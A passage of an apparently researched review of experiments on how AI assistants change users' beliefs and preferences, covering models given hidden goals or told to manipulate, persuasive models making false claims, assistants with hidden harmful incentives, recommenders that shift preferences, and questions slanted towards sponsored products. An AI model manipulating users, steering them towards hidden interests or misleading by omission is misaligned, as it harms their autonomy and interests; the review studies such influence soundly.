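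Participants gave their views on a scale from 0 to 100. Akbulut and colleagues counted a belief as *flipped* if the participant crossed the midpoint to the side the model or cards favoured. They counted it as *strengthened* if the participant started at the midpoint or on the favoured side and moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale, for example from 70 to 85. One version of the model had only the hidden goal and an instruction not to deceive. Another also had instructions to use manipulative tactics. The percentages below come from the published counts, and the last column compares the odds for the manipulative version with those for the cards.

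| Outcome | Cards | Hidden goal only | Told to manipulate | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, flipped | 31% | 46% | 49% | 2.1 |
| Policy, strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% | 1.5 |
| Finance, flipped | 35% | 62% | 65% | 3.4 |
| Finance, strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% | 4.8 |
| Health, flipped | 46% | 41% | 55% | 1.4 |
| Health, strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% | 1.0 |

Akbulut and colleagues conclude that the model was most effective in finance and least effective in health. That ranking depends heavily on how well the cards performed. The manipulative version strengthened beliefs more often in health (59%) than in finance (49%), but the health cards did almost as well as the model and the finance cards did poorly. The researchers suggest that the health cards, presented as focus-group reviews, may have been more appealing than the analysts' opinions on the finance cards. Participants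 also found the model less knowledgeable and more repetitive when it discussed health.

The experiments also included decisions that participants believed would affect their pay, and these changed less than the stated beliefs. In the policy experiments, 12% of card readers gave up part of their bonus for a campaign, as did 15% of those who had talked to either version of the model. The difference is not statistically significant. When the topic was health, about one in ten participants in every group paid for a trial of a supplement.

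In finance, 52% of participants who read a card staked a bonus on their investment, compared with 60% and 62% in the conversation groups. Participants staked the bonus on whatever mix of funds they had chosen, so the increase shows that more of them were willing to back their own decision, but not necessarily that more money went to the promoted fund.

### Persuasion and manipulation

Akbulut and colleagues use *persuasion* for any influence aimed at changing what someone believes or does. *Rational persuasion* gives people relevant facts and sound reasons, and succeeds only if they still accept these after scrutinizing them. *Manipulation* bypasses or weakens that scrutiny, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. On this view, manipulation wrongs people even when it fails, because it does not respect their ability to reason. Whether it also leaves them worse off depends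 on whether it works and what they do as a result.

Influence can be legitimate or manipulative whether it works by giving information or by shifting preferences. If an assistant falsely tells a student that a rival laptop overheats, it manipulates the student by changing a belief, and the student's answer to a belief question will change just as it would after a true warning. Asking people what they believe can therefore show that an assistant influenced them through information, but not that the influence was legitimate.

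Counting manipulative tactics does not measure how much people were influenced either. In the policy experiments, an AI classifier found at least one such tactic in 30.3% of responses from the version told to manipulate and in 8.8% from the other version, yet the two versions changed beliefs about equally often. The instruction to manipulate did affect some other results, such as belief flips in the health experiments.

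Individual tactics also had mixed results. Appeals to fear and guilt were more common in conversations that failed to change the participant's mind, while maligning an opposing group and casting doubt on people or institutions were more common in those that succeeded. These associations may not be causal, since a stubborn participant may have provoked more appeals to fear. The classifier was 95% accurate on clear examples but only 57% accurate on borderline ones, and such errors tend to hide real links between tactics and outcomes.

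### Facts and their accuracy

Experiments on politics suggest that AI models persuade mainly by making claims of fact. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with statements about an issue before and after a conversation. Most comparisons were with people who had no persuasive conversation, so the measured effects include everything the conversation did.

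The researchers randomly assigned the models one of eight strategies, such as telling stories, appealing to the participant's morals, or presenting facts and evidence. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 percentage points, while those told to present facts moved them by 10.6, more than with any other strategy. Strategies that produced more checkable claims were generally more persuasive, and each extra claim in a conversation was associated with a further 0.3 points of opinion change. Because the study tested only eight strategies, the strength of this relationship is very uncertain.

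Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, reached the same conclusion in experiments around elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. They randomly assigned which of the two leading candidates the model supported, so they could compare two groups that both discussed the election with an AI and differed only in which candidate it argued for. The effects on candidate preference were larger than those researchers typically find for video advertisements. According to PsyPost, the effect fell by more than half when the researchers prevented the models from using facts and evidence.

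That drop is stronger evidence than a correlation between claims and persuasion, because the researchers themselves removed the facts. But it doesn't show how the facts persuaded people. Participants may have learned something from them, or may have trusted a model more because it seemed well informed. Trust appears to matter. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT had the same instructions in every conversation, to argue for the consensus among economists, but was less persuasive when people perceived it as politically biased.

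The main outcome measures also do not show which beliefs changed. A rating of agreement, like an overall rating of a laptop, depends on both what people believe and what they want. A voter who hears that a tax rise would pay for 5,000 nurses may support it more because they had expected it to pay for fewer, or because the reminder makes them care more about nurses than about their tax bill.

Many of the models' claims were also false. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims and found that the training and instructions that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that about 60% of GPT-4o's claims were accurate when it was instructed to deliver facts, compared with about 80% under other strategies. Lin and colleagues found that models supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate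 claims in all three countries. Commentators quoted by Nature Asia note that this happened even though the models were explicitly instructed to be truthful.

This does not mean that false claims persuade better than true ones. Neither paper makes that claim, as an expert told Science Media Centre Spain. A model pressed to produce 25 facts in one conversation may run out of true ones. Checking each claim would not be enough to protect users, because accurate claims can still mislead by omission, as David Rand, a senior author of both papers, points out in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026).

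The changes were not all momentary. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants retained between 36% and 42% of the original shift in opinion.

### What a conversation adds to a message

Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether an assistant persuades people more through conversation than through a single written message. Some participants talked to a model, while others read a 200-word persuasive message that the same model wrote. Conversation was 41% more persuasive than the message with GPT-4o and 52% more persuasive with GPT-4.5, so the message had about two thirds of the effect of a conversation.

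The remaining third may not come from dialogue itself. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, which left room for many more claims than 200 words do. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic message.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, compared a conversation with a hint that gave no reasons. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability and rated their confidence. They then received advice on five of the questions. In the third of four experiments, some of the 420 students discussed each of these questions with GPT-4.5, while others saw only a hint that named an answer as correct.

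The last piece of advice was always wrong. It concerned the question that the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, which averaged 95%. Even so, 29% of students adopted the wrong answer. Confidence moved towards the wrong answer by an average of 29 points, where 100 is a move from complete certainty in one answer to complete certainty in the other.

This average probably combines large changes with small ones. A student who goes from 95% confidence in the right answer to 80% confidence in the wrong one moves 87.5 points. If the 29% who switched had all moved that far and nobody else had moved, the average would have been 25.

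The conversation persuaded 42% of students, and the hint persuaded 17%. Since the hint contained no arguments, the 25-percentage-point gap combines the effect of the arguments with any effect of discussing them. To isolate the effect of discussion, researchers would have to give another group the same arguments as a written text.

The researchers estimate that only about 3% of students would have switched by chance. The other 14 percentage points suggest that an assistant can change some people's answers merely by asserting something. The hint is the closest equivalent in these experiments to a MovieLens top pick, which recommended a film without arguing for it.

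Students became more sceptical only when they could see that the assistant was wrong. Some saw the correct answer after each piece of advice. Among those who had conversations, an assistant that had been right four times then persuaded 67% of students of a wrong answer, while one that had been wrong four times persuaded 21%. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

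People who ask an assistant what to buy are mostly like the students who got no feedback. A student who buys the K eventually finds out whether its battery lasts, but never whether the assistant was right about the laptops it advised against.

### Detail and tone

In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) varied how confidently an AI stated the same facts. The 304 participants judged claims of fact and statements of opinion, read one AI response to each, and judged them again. Each response gave either one fact and one source or several of each plus statistics, in hedged ("might"), neutral or assertive ("undoubtedly") wording. Every participant saw all six combinations with different claims, a within-user design like the one on MovieLens.

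Participants marked their belief on a slider from 0 to 100 that excluded the midpoint. Wu and colleagues recorded a *belief switch* if the answer crossed the midpoint. They also calculated a *belief shift*,

$$\text{shift} = a\,(x_{\text{after}} - x_{\text{before}}),$$

where $a$ is 1 if the AI supported the claim and −1 if it opposed it. Suppose someone puts the chance that a claim is true at 70%, reads that it is false, and lowers their answer to 55%. The shift is 15 points, but there is no switch. An experimenter who recorded only the final verdict would conclude that the response had no effect.

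Beliefs shifted towards the AI by an average of 10.6 points after hedged responses, 15.6 after neutral ones and 13.2 after assertive ones. Extra detail added an estimated 3.7 points. Compared with hedged responses, neutral responses produced more switches, but assertive ones did not. Tone can therefore change beliefs even when the facts stay the same. Responding to tone can be rational, since a hedge is a sign that the source is unsure.

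In 19% of cases, participants moved away from the AI's position, partly because some misread which side the AI was on. This misreading occurred in about 10% of cases, and three quarters of the participants who made it moved away from the AI's actual position. Some of the other reversals may be random movement of the slider. Wu and colleagues had no group that answered twice without reading a response, so they could not measure how much people's answers vary on their own.

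### Hidden incentives in everyday advice

In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) studied requests for practical advice, which are closer to how people use assistants than political debates are. Each of the 1,035 participants chose a question, such as whether to start investing or whether mental health apps help. They rated their belief in a related statement and their confidence in that belief, talked to GPT-4o, and rated both again.

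Some of the assistants had a hidden incentive that could harm the user, such as promoting paid products. Others had a hidden incentive to benefit the user, and the rest gave ordinary advice. The ordinary assistants are a good control for the effect of a hidden incentive, because users in all three groups discussed a topic of their choice with the same model and answered the same questions twice.

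Participants' ratings changed by almost 16 points on average, but this figure covers every kind of assistant and ignores direction. It would be about the same if half the participants had moved up 16 points at random and the other half had moved down 16. The direction of the changes is clearer evidence of influence. A harmful incentive about doubled the odds that participants moved towards the belief it favoured.

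As in the DeepMind experiments, detecting manipulation in the text was a poor way to predict its effect. Shen and colleagues scored the conversations with several existing methods for detecting manipulation or deception, and almost none of the scores were related to how far beliefs moved. The exception was a general rating of persuasiveness, with a correlation of only 0.14. Language models that read the conversation and the user's initial rating did better when asked to predict the final rating. Their predicted changes correlated with the real ones at 0.38 to 0.46, but the typical error was still 20 points or more, so reading transcripts can't replace asking users.

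The statements relate only indirectly to choice. Shen and colleagues measured a user's general opinion about a type of product, not the match value that the user expected from a particular one. A user might come to agree that paid mental health tools are "generally more effective than free practices" and still expect no benefit from using one.

### Beliefs about the alternatives

All these experiments follow one belief or one decision at a time. That is enough when exactly one of two possible answers is right, as in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, because a student who becomes more confident in one answer must become less confident in the other. Products are different because a user can come to think better of one laptop without thinking worse of its rivals.

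The DeepMind finance task shows what a single scale leaves out. According to the descriptions, the Global Market Fund gains about 8% in a good year and loses about 2% in a bad one, while the Future Innovation Fund gains or loses about 25%. An investor who puts the chance of a good year at 60% expects a return of 4% from the Global Market Fund and 5% from the Future Innovation Fund. If they dislike risk, they may still put most of their money in the Global Market Fund.

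Suppose the model then persuades this investor to move most of the money to the riskier fund. It may have convinced them that the chance of a good year is 70%, which raises the expected return to 5% for the Global Market Fund and 10% for the riskier fund. Or it may have convinced them that the Global Market Fund would lose 12% in a bad year, which lowers that fund's expected return to zero and leaves the other at 5%. The investor may also expect the same returns as before but mind the risk less, which is a preference shift.

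Either change in belief could produce the same new split between the funds, but the two investors could make different choices outside the experiment. If a savings account paid 3%, the investor who became more optimistic would still think both funds worth buying, while the one who came to doubt the Global Market Fund would now prefer the savings account to that fund. The experiment could not detect this difference because participants had to divide the whole sum between the two funds. Asking them what return they expected from each fund, and how sure they were, would distinguish the two changes in belief. If neither answer had changed, a shift in preferences would become the more likely explanation.

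## Evidence on changes in what users want

The MovieLens experiment could not have detected a preference shift, because the model behind it treats a film's match value for each user (how well it suits them) as fixed. The model does let the appeal of doing something else vary between visits, so a user may be keener to watch a film on Friday than on Monday. If a row of heist films had given a user a taste for the genre, Aridor and colleagues would have counted the extra viewing as an effect of information. The survey would not have revealed the mistake, because a new taste raises a film's expected rating just as a good review does.

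Comparing films within each user also hides any shift that affects many films at once. Suppose the top picks make a user like heist films more. All three sets contain about the same number of heist films, and the user becomes more likely to watch those films in every set, so the differences between the sets hardly change. To detect such a shift, researchers have to compare users who received different treatments.

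Users' answers about their beliefs can hint at whether their tastes have changed. Aridor and colleagues point out that these answers distinguish a user who avoids musicals out of uncertainty from one who knows they dislike them. In the model, new information barely changes the beliefs of people who are already certain. If someone who was sure they would hate musicals became equally sure they would love them, without having watched any, a change of taste would be a plausible explanation.

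### A changed weight or a changed belief

Suppose a student is choosing between two laptops, the L and the M. The L costs £600 and its battery lasts 8 hours. The M costs £800, and the student believes its battery lasts 12 hours. The student would pay £40 for each extra hour, so the M's four extra hours are worth £160 to them. That is less than the £200 difference in price, so they plan to buy the L.

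An assistant could change this plan by convincing the student that the M lasts 14 hours, which makes its extra battery life worth $6 \times £40 = £240$. It could also lead the student to value each extra hour at £60, which makes the four extra hours the student originally expected worth $4 \times £60 = £240$. In both cases the student buys the M and would pay up to £240 more for it than for the L, so neither the purchase nor a question about willingness to pay can show whether a belief or a weight changed.

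A student's choice between two laptops that the assistant never discussed can show whether the assistant changed what the student wants. The S costs £500 and has 6 hours of battery life, while the T costs £650 and has 9. The student sees these figures and trusts them. The T's extra battery life costs £50 an hour, so the T is worth buying for a student who values an extra hour at £60 but not for one who values it at £40.

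| | Value of an extra hour | Expected battery life of the M | L or M? | S or T? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the conversation | £40 | 12 hours | L | S |
| After a changed belief | £40 | 14 hours | M | S |
| After a changed weight | £60 | 12 hours | M | T |

This works only because £50 lies between the old weight and the new one. If the extra battery life cost £30 an hour, the student would choose the longer-lasting laptop with either weight, and at £80 an hour they would choose the cheaper one with either weight. Researchers don't know the weights in advance, so they need pairs of laptops with many different prices per extra hour. The price at which a student switches from one kind of laptop to the other is roughly what an hour is worth to them.

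The student's choice of the T rules out the explanation that they only changed their mind about the M, but they may still have formed a belief that affects how they judge every laptop. For example, if the assistant mentioned that the lecture halls have few sockets, the student would value battery life more in any laptop, but they would still want a computer that works all day, as they did before.

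### Tests for a preference shift

Researchers can use such pairs in an experiment where users choose one option from each of several pairs before talking to the assistant, then do the same with similar pairs afterwards. All the relevant facts are displayed each time. A control group makes the same choices but reads a plain list of facts instead of talking to the assistant. Suppose the share choosing laptops like the T rises from 30% to 45% among users of the assistant and from 30% to 33% in the control group. In that case, the assistant raised the share by 12 percentage points more than the list did.

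The result would show that users now trade price against battery life differently. To find out why, researchers could also ask about users' circumstances, such as how many hours a day they expect to spend away from a socket. If that number rose along with the value users place on battery life, a changed belief would be the more likely explanation. The method suits laptops better than films, because a few displayed facts cannot convey what watching a particular film is like.

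Repeating the choices after a delay shows whether a change lasts. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* that a choice made right after a chat may reflect only what is freshest in people's minds. If the student's valuation falls back from £60 to £40 within a week, the conversation probably just drew attention to battery life. A change that lasts a month looks more like a new preference, but it could also reflect a lasting belief. Even a brief change can have lasting effects, since a student who bought the M that afternoon still owns it.

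Researchers can also tell users how the assistant influenced them and ask whether they stand by their choice, as Salvi and colleagues did with eBook readers. If users change their minds, the original choice may have depended on an influence they do not accept, although annoyance at the researchers or the assistant could also change their minds. If users stand by the choice, the assistant may still have changed the standards by which they judge it.

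*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. But the developers trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, so it soothes her worries instead. Alice ends up eating fast food without guilt and is content, though this outcome would have horrified her at the start.

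Asking people in advance which kinds of influence they would welcome takes the earlier Alice's wishes into account, but earlier wishes are not always a better guide than later ones. In another example from the same paper, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would dislike the life once he had it. Comparing a person's answers from before and after the influence can show whether the earlier and later selves disagree, but not which one the assistant should have served.

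### A month of daily conversations

In August 2026, Shi and colleagues reported a study, run with OpenAI, that tested whether using ChatGPT for a month changes whom people want to talk to about personal matters. Participants talked to GPT-4o, now an old model, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they liked, and separately assigned them to use text or one of two kinds of voice.

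At the start and end, participants said whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues: a chatbot, a human online, a human in person, or no preference. They could select more than one.

| Group | Chose AI, start | Chose AI, end | Chose a human, start | Chose a human, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 981 participants | 25.4% | 31.9% | 82.1% | 76.5% |
| Personal topics | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
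| Any topic | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Non-personal topics | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |

At the end of the month, 31.9% of participants chose AI, and more than twice as many still chose a human. The two shares add up to more than 100%, so at least 8% of participants chose both, and not everyone who chose AI preferred it to people.

The group that discussed non-personal topics also used ChatGPT every day and answered the same question twice, but its members' answers hardly changed. So neither repeating the question nor getting used to the program explains the rise in the other groups. The share choosing AI rose 12.8 percentage points more in the personal group than in the non-personal group.

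Some of that difference may be due to who stayed in the study. At the start, 31.6% of the personal group chose AI, compared with 20.2% of the non-personal group. If the groups were about equal in size, random assignment would rarely produce such a large gap. The analysis includes only 981 of the 1,911 people who completed the first survey, and those who disliked confiding in a chatbot may have been more likely to drop out of the personal group. Shi and colleagues adjusted for initial preferences, but the people who remained may also have been more likely to warm to AI. The answers are also self-reports and do not show whom participants turned to.

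If the conversations did cause the change, people may have developed a new taste or learned a new belief from experience. Greater awareness is an unlikely explanation, since the survey listed the chatbot both times. People who confide in ChatGPT for a month learn how it responds, which they could only guess at before. Someone who finds it kinder than expected has learned about its match value, which the model of choice treats as information.

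Two shorter experiments by the same team suggest that such learning happens. The 944 participants described a recent emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or with another participant. They were then randomly assigned to one or the other for a five-minute text chat. Those who talked to an AI rated its emotional support 1.07 points higher, on a seven-point scale, than they had expected. Those among them who had wanted a human rated the AI's support about as high as people who wanted an AI had expected it to be.

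Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI said they would choose an AI over a human stranger next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. But 68% of the AI group and 62% of the human group had wanted an AI to begin with, according to the published counts. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from the conversations with people, which made participants more willing to choose a human. The comparison over time is rough because the wording of the question changed slightly. This shift too could be learning, since participants found their human partners much less judgmental than they had expected.

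These experiments still do not rule out a change in what participants wanted. Participants rated the importance of qualities such as emotional support and confidentiality only before the conversation, so the researchers could not tell whether those priorities changed. After the conversation, participants rated the partner they had talked to but not the alternative. Shi and colleagues do not report beliefs for the 28-day study.

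Researchers could also use paired choices with all the facts displayed here. They could ask people to choose between a listener who never judges but does not know them and one who knows them well but might judge, without saying whether either is an AI. If a month of personal conversations with an assistant made people more likely to choose the listener who never judges, they would be putting more weight on not being judged. If they became more likely to choose an AI only when the description identified it as one, they would probably have changed their beliefs about AI or grown attached to it.

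### Whether there was a preference to distort

To say that an assistant distorted what a user wants, we need some idea of what the user would have wanted otherwise. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose using the preferences users would have developed with a recommender that picks items at random, as an approximation to having no recommender. They consider baselines other than the user's earlier preferences because people's tastes also change on their own.

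They represent preferences as weights on the features of each item. If $x_t$ is the list of features of the item a user picks at time $t$, $u_t$ the user's weights under the actual recommender and $u_t^{\text{base}}$ the weights under the baseline, the distance between the two is

$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[x_t \cdot u_t - x_t \cdot u_t^{\text{base}}\right].$$

Suppose a video scores 1 on politics and 0 on everything else. If the user's weight on politics is 0.9 but would have been 0.5 under the baseline, watching the video adds 0.4 to the distance. A large total distance means users are choosing things they would otherwise have valued much less.

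In experiments with simulated users, a recommender that maximised long-term engagement drove users' preferences towards a single point, and one that considered only the next choice did so less strongly. Both patterns differed from the baseline. However, the paper notes that nobody had yet measured how much harmful influence on preferences occurs in practice.

Carroll and colleagues (2024) explain why a system might influence people even if its designers only want to satisfy them. In their example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories, which he dislikes. The first showing loses 100 points by his original preferences but turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later showing earns 100 points by his new ones. The total is positive from the third showing onwards, so a system that maximises the total, scoring each moment by Bob's preferences at the time, will convert him. The researchers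 compare eight rules for deciding which of a person's changing preferences should count, and find that each rule either permits objectionable influence or is so cautious that the system can often do nothing useful.

They also doubt that a person has a single true set of preferences. Their model combines preferences, beliefs and emotions into one "cognitive state", because the methods developers use to infer people's wants from their feedback do not separate the three.

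Many psychologists hold that people often form a preference only when someone asks for it. In the review article *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic illustrates this view by quoting a baseball umpire who says of pitches, "They ain't nothing till I call them." He argues that the evidence fits this view better than the view that people report preferences they already have.

Much of that evidence concerns *preference reversals*, in which people rank two options differently depending on how a researcher asks. In an experiment at a Las Vegas casino, Lichtenstein and Slovic offered gamblers two bets, played with chips worth 25 cents each. One had an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The other had a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Each bet wins nine chips on average.

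Gamblers chose a safer bet and a riskier one about equally often. But when they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, 87% of those who had chosen the safer bet put a higher price on the riskier one. Slovic explains that people setting a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it too little for the odds, whereas people choosing between bets give more weight to the odds. Economists who suspected a flaw in the experiments tried to eliminate these reversals, for instance with stronger incentives, but mostly failed.

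If preferences work this way, a student who has never compared laptops may have no figure in mind for an hour of battery life. The paired choices before the conversation might create the £40 figure, and the assistant might then help create the £60 one. In *The Construction of Preference*, a later book with the same title as the article, Lichtenstein and Slovic describe people as forming preferences on the spot from any available cues, even misleading ones. An assistant's remarks would be another cue. The questions would also need to take the same form before and after the conversation, because switching from choices to prices could produce a reversal even if the assistant had no influence.

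A control group can still show that people who talked to an assistant value battery life more than people who read a list of facts. But on this view the list is just another set of cues, so there is no special reason to treat the weights it produces as what the student really wants.

The control group's answers can also indicate which view better fits a particular decision. If people who never talk to the assistant make the same trade-offs a month apart, both when choosing and when naming prices, they have a preference that an assistant could distort. If their answers vary widely, they probably had little preference to distort. Which view fits probably depends on people's experience with the decision. Slovic reports that researchers finally eliminated preference reversals in markets where people made the same decisions repeatedly, got feedback and paid heavily for inconsistency. Someone who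 buys coffee every week may know quite well what they want from it, but someone choosing a first pension probably doesn't.

### Steering through questions

A change in what users choose can look like a preference shift even when their preferences stay the same. Li's test of questions slanted towards a sponsored product shows this, because its simulated users had fixed preferences.

Li describes two simulated headphone buyers who both answer "comfort" and get the same sponsored pair. One cares most about a feature the assistant never mentions, while the other does care most about comfort. For the second buyer, the sponsored pair is the better choice, scoring 0.801 on Li's utility scale against 0.530 for the rival. Someone who saw only the conversations could not tell the two buyers apart, and might wrongly conclude that both cared most about comfort.

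The slanted questions led to a worse product than neutral ones in 12 of the 40 test cases and a better one in none. A language model checked 20 of the slanted conversations and found every recommendation consistent with the user's answer. But when it assessed whether the questions had covered the main trade-off, it flagged all 20 conversations as one-sided. Adding a neutral question reduced the average loss to almost nothing.

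The test had no human participants, so it cannot show whether such questions also change what people want. Real users might start to care more about comfort because an assistant asked about it, especially if they had no settled preference beforehand. Researchers could find out by randomly varying which features the assistant asks about, then having users choose between two headphone models with all the facts displayed. If users who were asked about comfort paid more for it than users who weren't, the question would have changed their preferences as well as the recommendation.

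## Observation of assistants in use

Most of the experiments so far gave people a task, such as picking one eBook or dividing imaginary money between two funds. People who consult an assistant by choice ask their own questions, and often act on the answer later, on other websites. *From Prompt to Purchase* (Iannelli and Ai, 2026) followed users from their conversations to those websites. Its panel members, from two English-speaking markets, had agreed to share both their web browsing and their ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini conversations.

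### From the conversation to the brand's website

Iannelli and Ai calculated what changed after an assistant mentioned a brand as follows:

1. They found the mentions of brands from a fixed list of well-known consumer brands.
2. A small language model classed each mention as a recommendation ("consider the Garmin Forerunner"), a neutral mention ("you can use Samsung Pay") or a caution.
3. They kept only users with no recent contact with the brand. In the week before the answer, these users had not searched for the brand or visited its own site or a retailer's page for it, as far as the panel could record.
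4. They checked whether the user did each of these three things in the seven days after the answer.
5. They subtracted the same user's average over three earlier weeks, which began 14, 21 and 28 days before the answer.

Let $Y_0$ be 1 if the user searched for the brand in the week after the answer and 0 if not, and let $Y_{14}$, $Y_{21}$ and $Y_{28}$ record the same for the earlier weeks. The change for that mention is

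$$Y_0 - \tfrac{1}{3}(Y_{14} + Y_{21} + Y_{28}).$$

A user who searched for Garmin after the answer and in one of the three earlier weeks contributes $1 - \tfrac{1}{3} = \tfrac{2}{3}$. The estimated rise is the average of these differences over all mentions of one kind. The table gives the share of users who searched for the brand in the earlier weeks and after the answer, with the rise in percentage points. The last column covers brands that the assistant did not name when it recommended another brand in the same category.

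| What the user did | Recommended brand | Neutrally mentioned brand | Unnamed brand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searched for the brand | 2.9% to 7.2% (+4.3) | 2.5% to 4.3% (+1.8) | +0.6 |
| Visited its own site | 3.1% to 5.5% (+2.4) | 2.7% to 3.8% (+1.1) | +0.3 |
| Visited a retailer's page for it | 0.8% to 1.8% (+1.0) | 0.4% to 0.7% (+0.3) | +0.3 |

The third step matters because many mentions are of brands that people already use, as when an assistant explains "your Netflix download". Across all mentions, visits to the named brand's site in the three days before the answer were already 1.7 points higher than in the earlier weeks. Someone who has trouble with Netflix visits its site and also asks an assistant about it, so counting those visits would attribute the user's existing habits to the assistant.

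Data from earlier weeks cannot account for a new wish to buy something. A user who decides on Monday to buy a running watch will probably ask an assistant and look at watches in the same week. Iannelli and Ai therefore also compared brands within one answer, where the user, the week and the wish for a watch are the same. Searches rose by 4.4 points for recommended brands and 0.6 for unnamed ones. There was also a clear gap in visits to the brands' own sites, but not in visits to retailers' pages.

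### Neutral mentions and the exposure-only group

A neutral mention resembles what the exposure-only group on MovieLens received, because it makes a user aware of a brand without praising it. If neutral mentions and recommendations differed only in the praise, exposure would account for 42% of the rise in searches, 46% of the rise in site visits and 30% of the rise in retailer-page visits.

Recommendations and neutral mentions come from different conversations. Someone who asks which watch to buy gets recommendations, while someone who asks how to pay by phone gets a neutral mention of Samsung Pay. The person asking about watches is already shopping and might have searched for them anyway. A passing mention of Samsung Pay is also easier to overlook than a name in a list of suggestions. Both differences would make the share of the effect that comes from exposure look too small.

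Labelling errors have the opposite effect. Relabelling a sample with a stronger model showed that the small model had classed about 5% of the neutral mentions as recommendations. Fewer than one mention in ten is a recommendation, so by a rough calculation a third to a half of the mentions labelled as recommendations could be neutral. The true gap between the two kinds would then be wider than the measured one.

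If mentions mainly made people aware of brands, little-known brands should gain the most. Iannelli and Ai found no such pattern when they used Wikipedia page views to measure how well known each brand was. But their list contained only well-known brands, so the assistant was probably reminding most users of names they had already heard.

Users who were already dealing with a brand did not need a reminder, so a clear rise in their visits to the brand's site after a mention would have suggested that mentions work by giving users information. Their visits were only about 0.4 points higher in the three days after a mention than in the three days before. But few of these mentions were recommendations, so the result does not show whether praise influences existing customers.

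### Other explanations for the rises

What users tell an assistant about themselves affects which brands it recommends. Malthouse, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations*, asked six models for up to five brands of cordless drill. None of the 240 lists included Craftsman, a large American brand aimed at home users. When the requests described particular people, such as someone who watches YouTube tutorials and builds things at weekends, Craftsman appeared in 35% of lists. A user who gets a Craftsman recommendation may therefore have needs that would have led them to Craftsman anyway.

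Comparing brands within one answer does not solve this problem, because the recommended brand may suit the user better than the unnamed ones. Iannelli and Ai tried to reduce the problem by looking only at brands that the assistant brought up first. For these brands, the rises were 3.4, 2.2 and 0.7 points. Results also changed little when they left out users who had recently looked at any listed brand in the category. They acknowledge that a user's interest in a particular brand could still have prompted both the recommendation and the search, and that only a randomised design could rule this out.

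Interference can also make the unnamed brands a poor baseline, as with the control films on MovieLens. If recommending one watch leads users to search less for others, comparing named with unnamed brands overstates the effect of the recommendation.

The panel did not record purchases or beliefs. A user who searches for Garmin may only have remembered the name, may now think its watches are the best, or may want to check a claim they doubt.

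Iannelli and Ai work for Scrunch AI, which sells analyses based on this kind of measurement, so their conclusion that ordinary web analytics misses the influence of assistants is also an argument for buying the company's services. They do not publish the number of users and mentions, which they treat as commercially sensitive. The confidence interval for the rise in searches, 3.1 to 5.5 points, shows how precise the estimate is, but outsiders cannot judge how typical the panel is or repeat the analysis.

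### From the answer to the product page

*Straight to the Product* (Iannelli and Ai, 2026), a follow-up, covered specific products at twenty large retailers. In the day after an answer, visits to the named product's page at the named store rose from 0.02 to 2.07 per 100 answers. Visits showed no comparable rise around moments when the same people were equally active online but had received no answer naming any of the stores.

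On days when users opened any product page at the store, 44% viewed a product from their own answer. When Iannelli and Ai substituted an answer that someone else had received about the same store and product category, the figure was only 1.5%. In an earlier five-month period, the figures were 42% and 1.2%. The store's bestsellers therefore cannot explain the match. The user's own needs could still explain part of it, because someone who asks for a light watch with a long battery life is more likely to look at such a watch than someone who asks for a cheap one.

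After an assistant recommended a product or store, 89% of visits to the store showed no sign of the assistant's link, and 54% followed a web search. Adobe's count of retail visits from AI sources would miss most such visits.

Users also looked at products at the store that the assistant had not named. Views of these products rose from 1.4 to between 2.6 and 3.5 per 100 answers. An answer may therefore lead a user to consider products it doesn't mention, although someone in the mood to shop would also browse more.

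### Which brands and products assistants name

Audits, in which researchers put the same questions to assistants many times, show which options users are likely to hear about. Malthouse and colleagues found that all 240 lists of cordless drills contained the same five brands (DeWalt, Milwaukee, Makita, Bosch and Ryobi), the most a list could hold. The models could name Craftsman, which appeared in 81% of lists when the request borrowed language from the company's marketing.

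The researchers queried these models through a programming interface, without web search. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) instead studied what consumers see. They took 117 product questions written by real users and submitted each one three times to the ChatGPT and Gemini websites and to Google Search, which often displays an AI summary called an AI Overview.

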